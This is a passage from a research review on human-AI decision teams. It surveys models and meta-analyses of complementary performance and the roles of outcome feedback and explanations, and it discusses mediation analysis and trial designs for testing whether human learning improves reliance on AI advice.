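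Their simulations suggest that using a fixed selection increases the loss only modestly at moderate correlations. With two tests whose weights were chosen at random, the best fixed selection had a loss about 8% above the optimum at a correlation of 0.5, but almost twice the optimum at 0.99. Exploration also took longer at higher correlations. In one case, the algorithm stopped exploring after about 49 patients at a correlation of 0.6, but was still exploring after 150 at 0.99.

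Finding the best policy is also much harder when tests are correlated. The value of a test then depends on which others the doctor sees and has already learned, so the algorithm can't value each test separately and pick the highest, as it can with independent tests. Guan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### What the doctor learns from outcomes

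Both models assume that a doctor's weights approach the true ones if she uses the tests often enough. Noti and colleagues don't specify what feedback makes this happen, but people usually need to find out whether their predictions were right. Guan and colleagues assume that she sees the true outcome after every prediction and corrects her weights only for the tests she has seen.

That second assumption matters a great deal. In the simplified example, a doctor who always sees test 1 underreacts to it on every patient and never notices, even though she sees every outcome. A real doctor might forget about test 2 and learn how test 1 relates to outcomes. She would then find the best weight for predicting from test 1 alone, and the permanent loss of 0.25 would disappear. In the example with two equally useful tests and a correlation of 0.6, her eventual loss from a fixed selection would be 0.64,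 the same as from alternating.

Guan and colleagues leave this indirect kind of learning to future work. Their result therefore applies to a doctor who keeps a separate belief about each test and revises it only when she sees that test, but it may not hold for one who learns from outcomes more flexibly.

In both models, showing someone a test also reliably teaches it, but an experiment with people suggests that teaching is less dependable. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose suitable exercises for others. Using data from 142 participants, they trained policies to decide what kind of help to give on each question, such as a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. They trained some policies to maximise immediate accuracy and others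 to maximise learning.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policies consistently made people more accurate and achieved complementary performance. The learning policy taught people significantly more than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among those less inclined to effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the data contained only a weak signal about learning, and that none of the available kinds of help reliably taught people. A designer who chooses a learning policy may therefore reduce people's immediate accuracy without teaching them much.

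### A doctor who never has to decide whom to trust

Neither Noti and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues models reliance on advice. The doctor uses whatever tests the algorithm chooses, and the algorithm never suggests a diagnosis for her to accept or reject, so RSR and RAIR don't apply.

The doctor also can't achieve complementary team performance when the algorithm has the true weights. If the algorithm made the prediction itself from the same tests, its only loss would come from not using the hidden tests. The doctor has that loss too, plus any loss from her own errors, so at best she matches the algorithm. To outperform it, she would need information it doesn't have, such as whether the patient takes his medication.

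The models do support one part of the learning hypothesis, that the choice of help can change a person's skill and therefore the accuracy of her decisions. They do not show whether a doctor who had learned test 1 would also be better at spotting mistakes made by an AI that recommended diagnoses.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a decision closer to reliance. In the model, a doctor has some confidence that a patient is ill, sees the AI's confidence and decides whether to treat. She gradually learns from each patient's outcome which decision is best for each combination of her confidence and the AI's. If she distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and ten of the AI's, she has 40 combinations to learn.

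Learning is easier if the chance of illness never falls when either party's confidence rises. For each level of her own confidence, the doctor then needs to learn only how confident the AI must be before she should treat, which reduces the 40 combinations to four thresholds. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on eight datasets from earlier experiments with people. In seven of them, a learning algorithm that looked for thresholds made fewer serious mistakes than one that treated every combination separately. The learners were algorithms, so the results show how hard the problem is but not how well people would solve it. The model also keeps the doctor's skill fixed. If she became better at diagnosis, the same level of confidence would mean something different and she might have to learn new thresholds.

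*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how a person's skill and her reliance on AI change together. The person delegates a share of her tasks to an AI and does the rest herself. Her skill grows with the tasks she does and fades with those she delegates. She delegates more when the AI performs better than she does, and less when it performs worse.

This feedback leads her either to become fully skilled and stop using the AI, or to lose her skill and delegate everything. Suppose she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the model's default settings, she ends up skilled if she initially delegates slightly less than a third of her tasks, and unskilled if she delegates slightly more. A better AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely, even though it improves her results at first.

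Huang and Vishnoi reach a bleaker conclusion than Noti and colleagues largely because their main model assumes that a person learns nothing from a task the AI does for her. Noti and colleagues assume that a doctor learns from every test the algorithm shows her. The trainees who read lung scans with AI help and later did better without it were closer to Noti and colleagues' doctor, while the people who copied solutions to fraction problems were closer to the person in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Huang and Vishnoi report that the two outcomes persist when they allow for some learning from the AI. But the person in their model chooses only how much to delegate, not which tasks, so the model can't show whether more skill would help her follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

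## Outcome feedback and explanations across 74 studies

A doctor in these models has many patients to learn from, but participants in most experiments on AI advice have one short session and never find out the right answers. The results may therefore understate how well people and AI could work together.

### The average team does worse than its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included a paper only if it reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate an effect size. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several kinds of help or used several measures of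 performance.

The effect size for synergy is

$$\frac{\text{team's average} - \text{average of the better party alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with a small correction for sample size. It is positive when the team achieves CTP. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. In an experiment where the standard deviation is ten percentage points, that would put the team 2.3 points below the better of its two members. The teams still did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64.

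Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy, but the type of task and the relative ability of the human and the AI did.

| Comparison | Average synergy |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19 |
| People better than the AI when each works alone | 0.46 |
| AI better than people when each works alone | −0.54 |

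The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the last two rows is much clearer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. They cite the experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, where the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People scored 55% alone on fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

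But people could produce this pattern even if they handled disagreements equally well in both situations, because favouring their own answers does less harm when those answers are more often right. Suppose they always keep 85% of their right answers when the AI is wrong and accept 40% of its corrections, which is close to what the clinicians did in several of the medical studies. Suppose also that in 100 cases, the better party is right in 20 disagreements and the weaker party in 12. If the person is the better party, the AI's advice corrects 4.8 of her errors and spoils 3 of her right answers, so the team gets 1.8 more cases right than she would alone. If the AI is the better party, she avoids 10.2 of its errors but rejects 12 of its right answers, so the team gets 1.8 fewer cases right than the AI would alone.

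More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code newer experiments with generative AI. Average synergy was −0.35 across the 171 effect sizes that included the performance of the AI working alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the paper reports no comparison of experiments with and without outcome feedback.

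### How little the typical study lets people learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies from the first meta-analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn. In August 2026 they revised their paper, originally titled *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, and it now has the more cautious title *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

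Across the paper's 370 effect sizes, the typical participant completed one session of about 30 trials, with no practice trials or outcome feedback. None of the effect sizes came from routine work. 98 effect sizes came from conditions with feedback, almost always after every trial, but they came from only ten of the 74 studies (the paper's own list names 11). Only three of those ten studies examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session.

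Berger and colleagues report the same gap in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of study designs by Lai and others, in which only six of the 124 studies offered outcome feedback. Both reviews draw mostly on recent research in human-computer interaction. Older work on automation and on human judgement may have paid more attention to learning, and Berger and colleagues recommend that future reviews include it.

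### Synergy with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in conditions with and without feedback. The 95% credible intervals are in brackets. Each has a 95% probability of containing the true average if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | No feedback | Feedback | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 2.4 |
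| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 21 |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.59 |

A Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses. Here, one hypothesis is that feedback is associated with a difference in synergy, and the other is that it isn't. The researchers started with even odds, so a Bayes factor of 2.4 raises the probability of a difference from 50% to 70%, which is weak evidence. A factor of 21 raises it to 95%, and one of 0.59 lowers it to 37%.

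The evidence is therefore strongest for conditions with explanations, where the estimated difference is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). This is mostly because results without feedback were poor. With feedback, the estimate is 0.30 and its interval includes zero, so people who get both explanations and feedback may not achieve CTP on average.

Results also varied greatly between experiments. Among conditions with explanations, the model's estimate of the standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.8. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 64% of set-ups with feedback would achieve complementary team performance (CTP), compared with about 35% of those without. Even if feedback caused the whole difference, adding it would not guarantee CTP.

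### Why explanations might need feedback

Several earlier experiments found that explanations can make wrong advice look convincing. Feedback gives people a way to learn which explanations to believe.

Suppose the wildlife volunteer's classifier highlights the part of the photograph that most influenced its answer. On 80 of 100 photographs it highlights the bird, and it is right on 90% of these. On the other 20 it highlights the branches behind the bird, and it is right on 40%. The volunteer alone is right on 60% of each group. If she uses the AI's answer when it highlights the bird and her own when it highlights the branches, she gets 72 + 12 = 84 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 60 for her alone.

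To do this, she has to know that a suggestion is more likely to be wrong when branches are highlighted. She might guess this, but she can't check it without feedback, and the highlighting may make every suggestion look well reasoned. If she had feedback but no highlighting, she could learn that the AI is right 80% of the time but not which suggestions to doubt. On this account, explanations and feedback help more in combination than they do separately.

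A typical session may still be too short. In 30 trials, she would see highlighted branches only about six times, and there is an 18% chance that the AI would get at least four of those right and so appear more reliable than she is.

### Other explanations for the difference

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues' models don't include any other study features that might explain the difference in results.

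The relative ability of people and AI could explain the difference of 0.60. Average synergy was 1.00 higher when people were better than the AI than when the AI was better. If the share of comparisons in which people were better was 60 percentage points higher with feedback than without, that alone could produce the whole difference. Such an imbalance would be surprising across dozens of studies, but not across the five listed publications that combined feedback with explanations.

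One of the five is the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law-school admission questions. Its teams achieved CTP on average whether or not they saw explanations, so its positive synergy can't be credited to combining explanations with feedback. The researchers also matched people and the AI in accuracy, which leaves more room for a team to beat both. After reanalysing the admission questions, Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations specifically to help people tell where the AI will succeed and where it will fail.

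Berger and colleagues also fitted separate models to conditions with and without explanations. They found good evidence that feedback made a difference with explanations, and little evidence that it did without them. This does not establish that feedback matters more with explanations, because the estimates without explanations are so imprecise that feedback could have a substantial effect there too.

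Some weaknesses of the data could hide a benefit of learning. Most studies report only an average over the whole session. Suppose an AI is right 72% of the time, and volunteers who use it score 66% on their first ten photographs, 70% on the next ten and 77% on the last ten. They outperform the AI by the end, but the study would count as a failure to do so because their average is only 71%.

Feedback can also improve people's performance without any AI advice. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to identify which text an AI had written. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken strategy that feedback would have exposed. If feedback teaches the task in this way, it may raise synergy when the AI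 performs better than people. When people perform better than the AI and those working alone also get feedback, it raises the score that the team has to beat.

### Two experiments that varied feedback

A stronger test randomly assigns both feedback and explanations. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024) reports two experiments that did this, with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They first made their estimates alone, then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own.

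Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates overall, or its estimate for that couple. Within each group, half the conditions included feedback on what the couple had decided. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the AI's estimate and how far their final estimate was from the outcome.

| Effect of feedback, in standard deviations | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
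|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the AI | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| Error in the final estimate | −0.16 | −0.05 (not significant) |

The figures are midpoints of the published confidence intervals. Feedback clearly made people give the AI more weight, but improved their estimates less. Explanations did not reduce errors and showed no sign of working better with feedback.

This counts against the idea that explanations become useful as soon as people can check them, but not decisively. The effects look smaller than those in the meta-analysis partly because Ahn and colleagues scaled them by the variation in single estimates. Luck affects a person's average over ten couples less, so the same improvement would look larger if scaled by the variation in those averages. Participants also had only ten scored couples to learn from, and the bar charts may have contained no clue to the AI's mistakes, in which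 case feedback could not have taught people to find one.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that feedback helped so little because it made people's responses more extreme. The share of estimates that moved beyond the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. (In an exploratory analysis, people who had just lost accuracy by following the AI gave it less weight next time.) Moving away from the AI's estimate was associated with worse results. But moving past it was not harmful in itself, and on average the benefit kept growing until people had moved about twice the distance from their initial estimate to the AI's.

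The choice of measure may explain part of this. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date. Answering 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while the overconfident answer of 100% gives 0.30. The researchers paid participants according to squared error, which rewards the honest answer of 70%, but their main analysis used absolute error. An overconfident participant could therefore seem more accurate without having learned anything about when the AI was right.

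In a later randomised test, the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, only students who received feedback relied more on the assistant with the better record. Feedback seemed to have a somewhat larger effect in conversations than with one-line hints, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The experiment could not test synergy because the final advice was always wrong.

Both experiments show that feedback changes how much people rely on an AI, but neither shows that explanations and feedback have a larger combined effect than one would expect from each alone. That interaction is the most distinctive suggestion in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis.

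### When feedback teaches little

People learn most from feedback when it is prompt, accurate and frequent, and when the AI's errors correlate with something they can see. The assembly-line game came close to these conditions, with immediate results and visible clues, but much real work is less favourable for learning.

Jones and colleagues point out that people who act on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for the result. By then they may have forgotten why they trusted the advice and may have made many similar decisions. Outcomes also have several causes, so someone who follows an AI's advice on a job application and is turned down can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a clear answer.

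Blame is harder still to assign when there are several advisers. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played six games in which AI agents made recommendations at each decision point, and the researchers examined how the result of one game affected strategy in the next. People can't tell from a poor final score alone which recommendation caused it, and participants were biased in how they attributed the errors.

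Feedback may also be wrong. Suppose each photograph has two possible answers, and the volunteer wants to find out whether a classifier is right on 90% or 60% of shaded birds. If the expert who checks the photographs gets one in five wrong, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will appear right 74% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will appear right 56%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, and the volunteer needs nearly four times as many photographs to tell the two apart with the same confidence.

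Even perfect feedback can't teach a user where an AI fails if its errors have no connection to anything she can see. If an image classifier fails because of tiny variations that no person would notice, she can learn how often it is right but not which suggestions to reject. Feedback can then help her do as well as the more accurate of the two, herself or the AI, but no better, unless she can tell when her own answers are reliable. She may even do worse if she mistakes a run of random errors for a pattern and starts rejecting good advice.

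## Experiments that can show whether learning improves the team

Suppose volunteers in a wildlife survey label more birds correctly when labelled examples appear beside the classifier's suggestions. To show that learning was responsible, a researcher has to separate the improvement due to learning from the improvement due to other causes, such as greater trust in the classifier.

### The mediation equations

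The standard method uses two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aT + e_1$$

$$Y = i_2 + c'T + bM + e_2$$

Here $T$ is 1 for volunteers who see examples and 0 for the others. The mediator $M$ is a volunteer's score on an unaided test, and the outcome $Y$ is a measure such as her accuracy with the AI. The constants $i_1$ and $i_2$ are baselines, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ stand for everything else that affects each score.

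The indirect effect, $a \cdot b$, is the part of the examples' effect that passes through learning. If examples raise test scores by 8 points, and each extra point on the test raises accuracy with the AI by 0.5 points, the indirect effect is 4 points. The direct effect, $c'$, includes every other way the examples change accuracy with the AI, and the two add up to the total effect.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the experiment, so a researcher can trust the estimates of $a$ and the total effect. It doesn't justify the estimate of $b$, because nobody randomly assigned how much each volunteer learned. Estimating $b$ requires an extra assumption, which Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010) call "sequential ignorability" in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*. The treatment must be as good as random, which the experimenter can ensure. The mediator, here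 how much each volunteer learned, must also be as good as random among people who had the same treatment and the same characteristics beforehand.

One example is a trial with 1,801 unemployed workers, some of whom attended job-search workshops. The researchers wanted to know whether the workshops reduced depression by making people more confident in their job search. Researchers can assign people to workshops at random, but the people who gain the most confidence may still differ from the rest in ways that also protect them from depression.

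Effort could cause the same problem in the bird survey. Suppose that half the volunteers are careful, half are careless, and learning has no effect on accuracy with the AI.

| Volunteers | Test score without examples | Test score with examples | Accuracy with the AI, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| Careful | 60 | 68 | 75 |

Within each column of test scores, volunteers who score 10 points higher on the test are 5 points more accurate with the AI, so the regression gives $b = 0.5$. Examples raise test scores by 8 points, so the estimated indirect effect is $8 \times 0.5 = 4$ points. The total effect is zero, so the estimated direct effect is −4 points. A researcher would conclude that examples help through learning and do equal harm in some other way, and both conclusions would be wrong.

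Measuring effort before the experiment and adjusting for it would help. But examples might also make people try harder by making the task more interesting. The method can adjust only for characteristics people had before the treatment, so it can't correct for changes in effort that the treatment causes.

A researcher can at least calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. Imai, Keele and Tingley do this with the correlation between $e_1$ and $e_2$, which is zero if the assumption holds. In the job-search trial, the estimated indirect effect for people who attended the workshops fell to zero at a correlation of about −0.17. In another study, the effect did not reach zero until the correlation was 0.48. No fixed threshold separates safe results from unsafe ones, but the job-search result is clearly more fragile.

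The equations also assume that learning has the same effect in both groups. In the 2023 bird experiment, the link between learning and RAIR ran in opposite directions in the two groups, so a single $b$ could not describe both. Adding a term $d \cdot T \cdot M$ to the second equation lets the effect differ between groups. The indirect effect becomes $a(b + dT)$, with one value for people who see examples and another for people who don't.

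Without the second part of the assumption, an experiment that randomises only the treatment cannot show even whether learning helps or harms, however many people take part. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that, when the mediator and outcome each have two possible values, the range of indirect effects compatible with the data always includes zero. Finding out which it does requires a better design or a further assumption.

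### Measuring learning first

The simplest improvement is to finish measuring learning before measuring reliance, which the 2023 experiment didn't do. Volunteers first practise with the AI, half of them with examples, and then take an unaided test. After the test, they work through a new set of photographs with the AI, and everyone sees the same display.

Because the test comes before the final set, good reliance in the final set cannot have caused the high test scores. Everyone also sees the same display in the final set, without examples to match each bird against, so any difference between the groups must come from what they learned in practice. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) recommends giving groups different histories followed by common conditions.

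The design therefore shows whether examples have a lasting effect on reliance, but not whether learning the birds caused that effect. Careful volunteers would still do better both on the test and with the AI, and the examples might have improved people's understanding of the AI rather than of the birds.

### Teaching people directly

A researcher can test how skill affects reliance on the AI by teaching the skill separately. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, get a lesson on telling crows, anis, cowbirds and grackles apart. The other half get an equally long lesson on other birds. Everyone then uses the same AI to identify the four black species.

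Careful volunteers are equally common in both halves, so differences in effort no longer confound the comparison. The AI played no part in the lesson, so the lesson can't have taught anyone about it. A difference in reliance between the halves would be good evidence that lessons of this kind change how people handle advice, though a lesson may raise people's confidence as well as their skill.

Even if one experiment shows that examples increase learning and another shows that learning improves teamwork, it doesn't follow that examples improve teamwork through learning. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto warn that the people who learn from examples may not be the people whose teamwork benefits from learning.

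Suppose examples raise beginners' test scores by 10 points and do nothing for experienced birders. Suppose also that each point of learning lowers a beginner's accuracy with the AI by 0.2 points, because beginners become overconfident, and raises an experienced birder's accuracy by 0.6. If the two groups are the same size, examples raise scores by 5 points on average, and each point of learning adds 0.2 points of accuracy on average. Multiplying these averages would give a benefit of 1 point. But only the beginners learn, and they each lose 2 points of accuracy, so the true average effect through learning is a loss of 1 point.

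### Crossing training with assistance

A third option is to randomise both the training and the help people get later. This makes four groups: trained or untrained people, deciding with or without the AI. A lung-scan study by He, Li and colleagues used this design, with training that either included AI input or did not.

The design shows how much training helps people who work alone and how much it helps people who work with the AI. Using the difference between those two gains (the interaction) as the test would often give the wrong answer, because it assumes that training must help more with the AI if it improves reliance. In the earlier example in which the volunteer learned some birds the AI knows and some it misses, her own score rose by 15 points and the team's by only about half as much. The interaction was negative, yet the pair went from failing to achieve CTP to achieving it. The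 team gained less because an AI already corrects many of an untrained person's mistakes, which leaves less for training to improve.

Comparing four groups also can't show what people learned from the training. In another version of their paper, *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't identify the cognitive processes behind the improvement. Adding a fifth group that gets the same training from correctly labelled scans, without the AI, would help separate learning the task from getting used to the AI.

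### Two experiments in parallel

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose randomly assigning participants to one of two parallel experiments. In the first, the researcher randomises only the treatment, then measures the mediator and the outcome. In the second, the researcher randomises both the treatment and the mediator.

Suppose that in the first experiment, examples raise accuracy with the AI by 5 points. In the second, the researcher brings some volunteers to a test score of 60% and others to 75%, whether or not they see examples. If examples still add 2 points at both skill levels, those 2 points can't have come through learning, and the other 3 are the indirect effect.

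This calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that skill has the same effect whether people picked it up from the examples or were taught it by the researcher. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto call this "consistency", and a lesson would violate it if it also suggested to volunteers that the study was about catching the AI's mistakes. The second is that, for each person, the direct effect of examples is the same at every level of skill. The second experiment can show whether this holds on average, but differences in opposite directions could cancel out across people. Without this assumption, the researcher gets only a range for the indirect effect, though that range can sometimes exclude zero, which the ordinary design's range cannot.

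Experimenters cannot set a person's skill exactly. They can teach everyone until each person scores 75%, but slow learners will then have practised for longer. Selecting the people who happen to score 75% after the treatment is worse, as Heydari points out, because it undoes the randomisation.

The researcher can instead encourage learning, for example by offering a random half of the volunteers an extra lesson. The results apply only to people who learn more because of the offer. They are valid only if the offer affects reliance solely through learning and nobody learns less because of it. A cash prize for high test scores would be a poor choice, since it might also make people try harder when they work with the AI.

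Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto also describe a crossover design, in which each person experiences both conditions in turn. The design assumes that nothing carries over from the first condition to the second, so it doesn't suit a study of learning, which does carry over.

Another approach is to change whether people's skill is useful without changing the skill itself. According to Heydari, the stronger evidence for a mediator comes from a second randomised intervention that changes either the mediator or its consequences. After practice, some volunteers could continue with their four species while others switch to four new ones, with the same AI and the same pattern of errors. If examples help because they teach people to recognise those particular birds, the benefit should largely disappear with the new species.

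### Crossing feedback with explanations

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help when people can check them against outcomes. Testing this requires a different experiment, with four groups that receive feedback, explanations, both or neither. Researchers can then test whether explanations help people who get feedback more than people who don't.

Berger and colleagues ran 12 additional models that added the features Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to the comparison of conditions with and without feedback. The effects kept the same direction in all 12. This makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the result, but random assignment also accounts for differences that nobody recorded.

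Ahn and colleagues have already crossed feedback with explanations in an experiment that used predictions about speed-dating couples. A follow-up should record how often people follow right and wrong advice, and use explanations that contain a clue to the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues analyzed trial-by-trial data from three of the studies and found that people came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time only when informative signals were available.

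A clear interaction wouldn't show which kind of learning caused it, but a researcher can narrow this down by varying the feedback. For example, the researcher could give volunteers a table of how often the classifier was right in shade and in good light, based on photographs they never see. They would then learn about the AI without learning to recognise a cowbird.

### Telling the kinds of learning apart

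Whichever design a researcher chooses, each kind of learning needs its own measurement.

Experiments can measure how well people have learned the task by testing them on new cases without AI advice or feedback. Longer tests are more precise. If a volunteer's true accuracy is 70%, chance alone gives her score a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on a test of eight photographs and 7 points on a test of 40. Taking tests also gives people practice, so Heydari suggests randomly varying how often they take them.

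Asking people to predict whether the AI will be right on new cases measures their mental model of it. But if volunteers see a bird classifier's suggestion before they predict, those who recognise the bird will know whether the suggestion is right without understanding the classifier. It is better to withhold the suggestion, tell everyone the species, and ask, "Will the classifier get this one right?" Someone who has noticed that the classifier makes more mistakes on birds in shade can then do well even if she couldn't have named the bird.

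Self-assessment requires confidence ratings, which volunteers should give with their first answers, before they see any advice. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures how far a person's probabilities are from how often the answers are right, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when a person gives different probabilities to answers that differ in how often they are right. Uncertainty depends only on how often the outcome occurs.

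A volunteer who is right 70% of the time but always says she is 90% sure has a reliability of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and a resolution of zero. If she learns to say 70% every time, her reliability improves to zero, the best possible score, but she still can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. If she instead learns to say 95% on half of the photographs and 45% on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half, her reliability is still zero and her resolution rises to 0.0625. Only this last change gives her a reason to defer to the AI on some photographs and not on others.

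*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the distinction matters in practice. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgments with feedback, then 100 more in which they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment, and then took a test without the AI. The AI was right about 94% of the time in every group. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected, more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

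Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their average reliability improved from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. Classification accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no sign of a difference between them. The cautious display therefore improved people's self-assessment but gave them no noticeable advantage at the task.

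It did so mainly by making them less certain in general. The researchers found no sign that people had learned which cells deserved more doubt. This might help someone follow an AI's advice about as often as she should, but it wouldn't help her recognize when to follow it. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody made decisions with the AI's advice in front of them.

As a further check, the researcher can switch the AI halfway through without telling the volunteers, using a new classifier that is equally accurate but fails on different birds. Volunteers who had learned where the first classifier fails should start accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting correct ones, while those who had learned to identify the birds should cope better. A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a volunteer learned only where the first classifier fails, because they may have become skilled at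 identifying exactly the birds it missed. Heydari describes two learning histories that leave people with the same unaided accuracy of 68% but differ in how many of the AI's mistakes those people can correct, so a different way of working with the AI suits each. The researcher should therefore record which cases the person and the AI each get wrong, as well as how many.

### A human benchmark that moves

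A fixed AI has the same expected score throughout an experiment, but people improve with practice and may lose skills they stop using. Heydari uses the term "adaptive complementarity" for designing human-AI work with these changes in mind, which means judging an arrangement by the skills and habits it creates as well as by its immediate results.

Heydari gives an example of how a changing benchmark can mislead.

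| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the AI | 90 | 85 |
| Person alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Team's lead over the person | 10 | 15 |
| Team's lead over the better of the two | 10 | 10 |

The team has become worse, but its lead over the person alone has grown because the person's skill has fallen even faster. The team's lead over the better of the person and the AI stays at 10 points only because the AI is now the better of the two.

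Testing someone without the AI after she has been using it shows what she can do now, but not what she could have done if she had spent the same time working without it. If practising without the AI would have raised her score from 80 to 88, a later team score of 85 is worse than what she would have achieved by herself. So besides measuring the team and the AI alone, a study of complementary team performance needs a separate group that practises without the AI for as long as the others use it.

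"As long" can mean the same number of cases or the same number of minutes. In the bird experiment, people who saw examples spent 40% longer on the same photographs. The group working alone should also get the same feedback and labelled examples. Otherwise, whatever people learned from those would look like an effect of the AI.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) turn these comparisons into a trial design. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. In their design, one group always has the algorithm, one never does, some groups start late and some stop early. They call it a "stepped double wedge" because both the late starts and the early stops are staggered over time.

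Here are invented results for the last photographs of a session.

| AI help | Accuracy on the last photographs |
|---|---|
| Never | 68 |
| On the last photographs only | 74 |
| Throughout | 79 |
| On all but the last photographs | 72 |

The AI adds 6 points for people who have never used it before, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. Having used it all along adds another 5 points, the habituation effect, for a global effect of 11 points. The skilling effect is 4 points, which is how much better people who have just lost the AI do than people who never had it. A negative skilling effect would mean that using the AI had left people less skilled.

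Many trials instead decide at random, for each case, whether the person sees the AI's advice. A volunteer then brings what she learned on her assisted photographs to the unassisted ones, so her unassisted scores also reflect her experience with the AI. Suppose having the AI on half the photographs produces half the habituation and half the skilling. On the last photographs she would score 76.5 with the AI and 70 without it. The estimated benefit would be 6.5 points, but the difference between always having the AI and never having it is 11.

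The double wedge needs more people, because many of them are in groups that start late or stop early. It also doesn't explain why behaviour changes. A habituation effect below zero could mean that people had started accepting all the AI's advice or ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing participants. Recording participants' answers before they see the advice would also help, because RAIR would rise and RSR would fall if they were accepting everything, and the reverse would happen if they were ignoring the AI.

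### What a rational participant could have known

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025) that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if a perfectly rational participant could work out the best decision from the information provided. The participant needs to know the possible choices, the possible outcomes and how her answers will be scored, and she needs enough information about how the signals she sees relate to the outcomes.

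An earlier version, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), applied this standard to recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met the standard in at least one condition.

The paper gives the example of an invented study in which participants decide whether to book a flight, with help from an AI that predicts delays. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and see a figure for its confidence. But nobody tells them how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure takes account of the AI's prediction, so even a rational participant couldn't calculate the chance of a delay. If participants then follow a lot of wrong advice, the researchers can't conclude that they relied on the AI too much.

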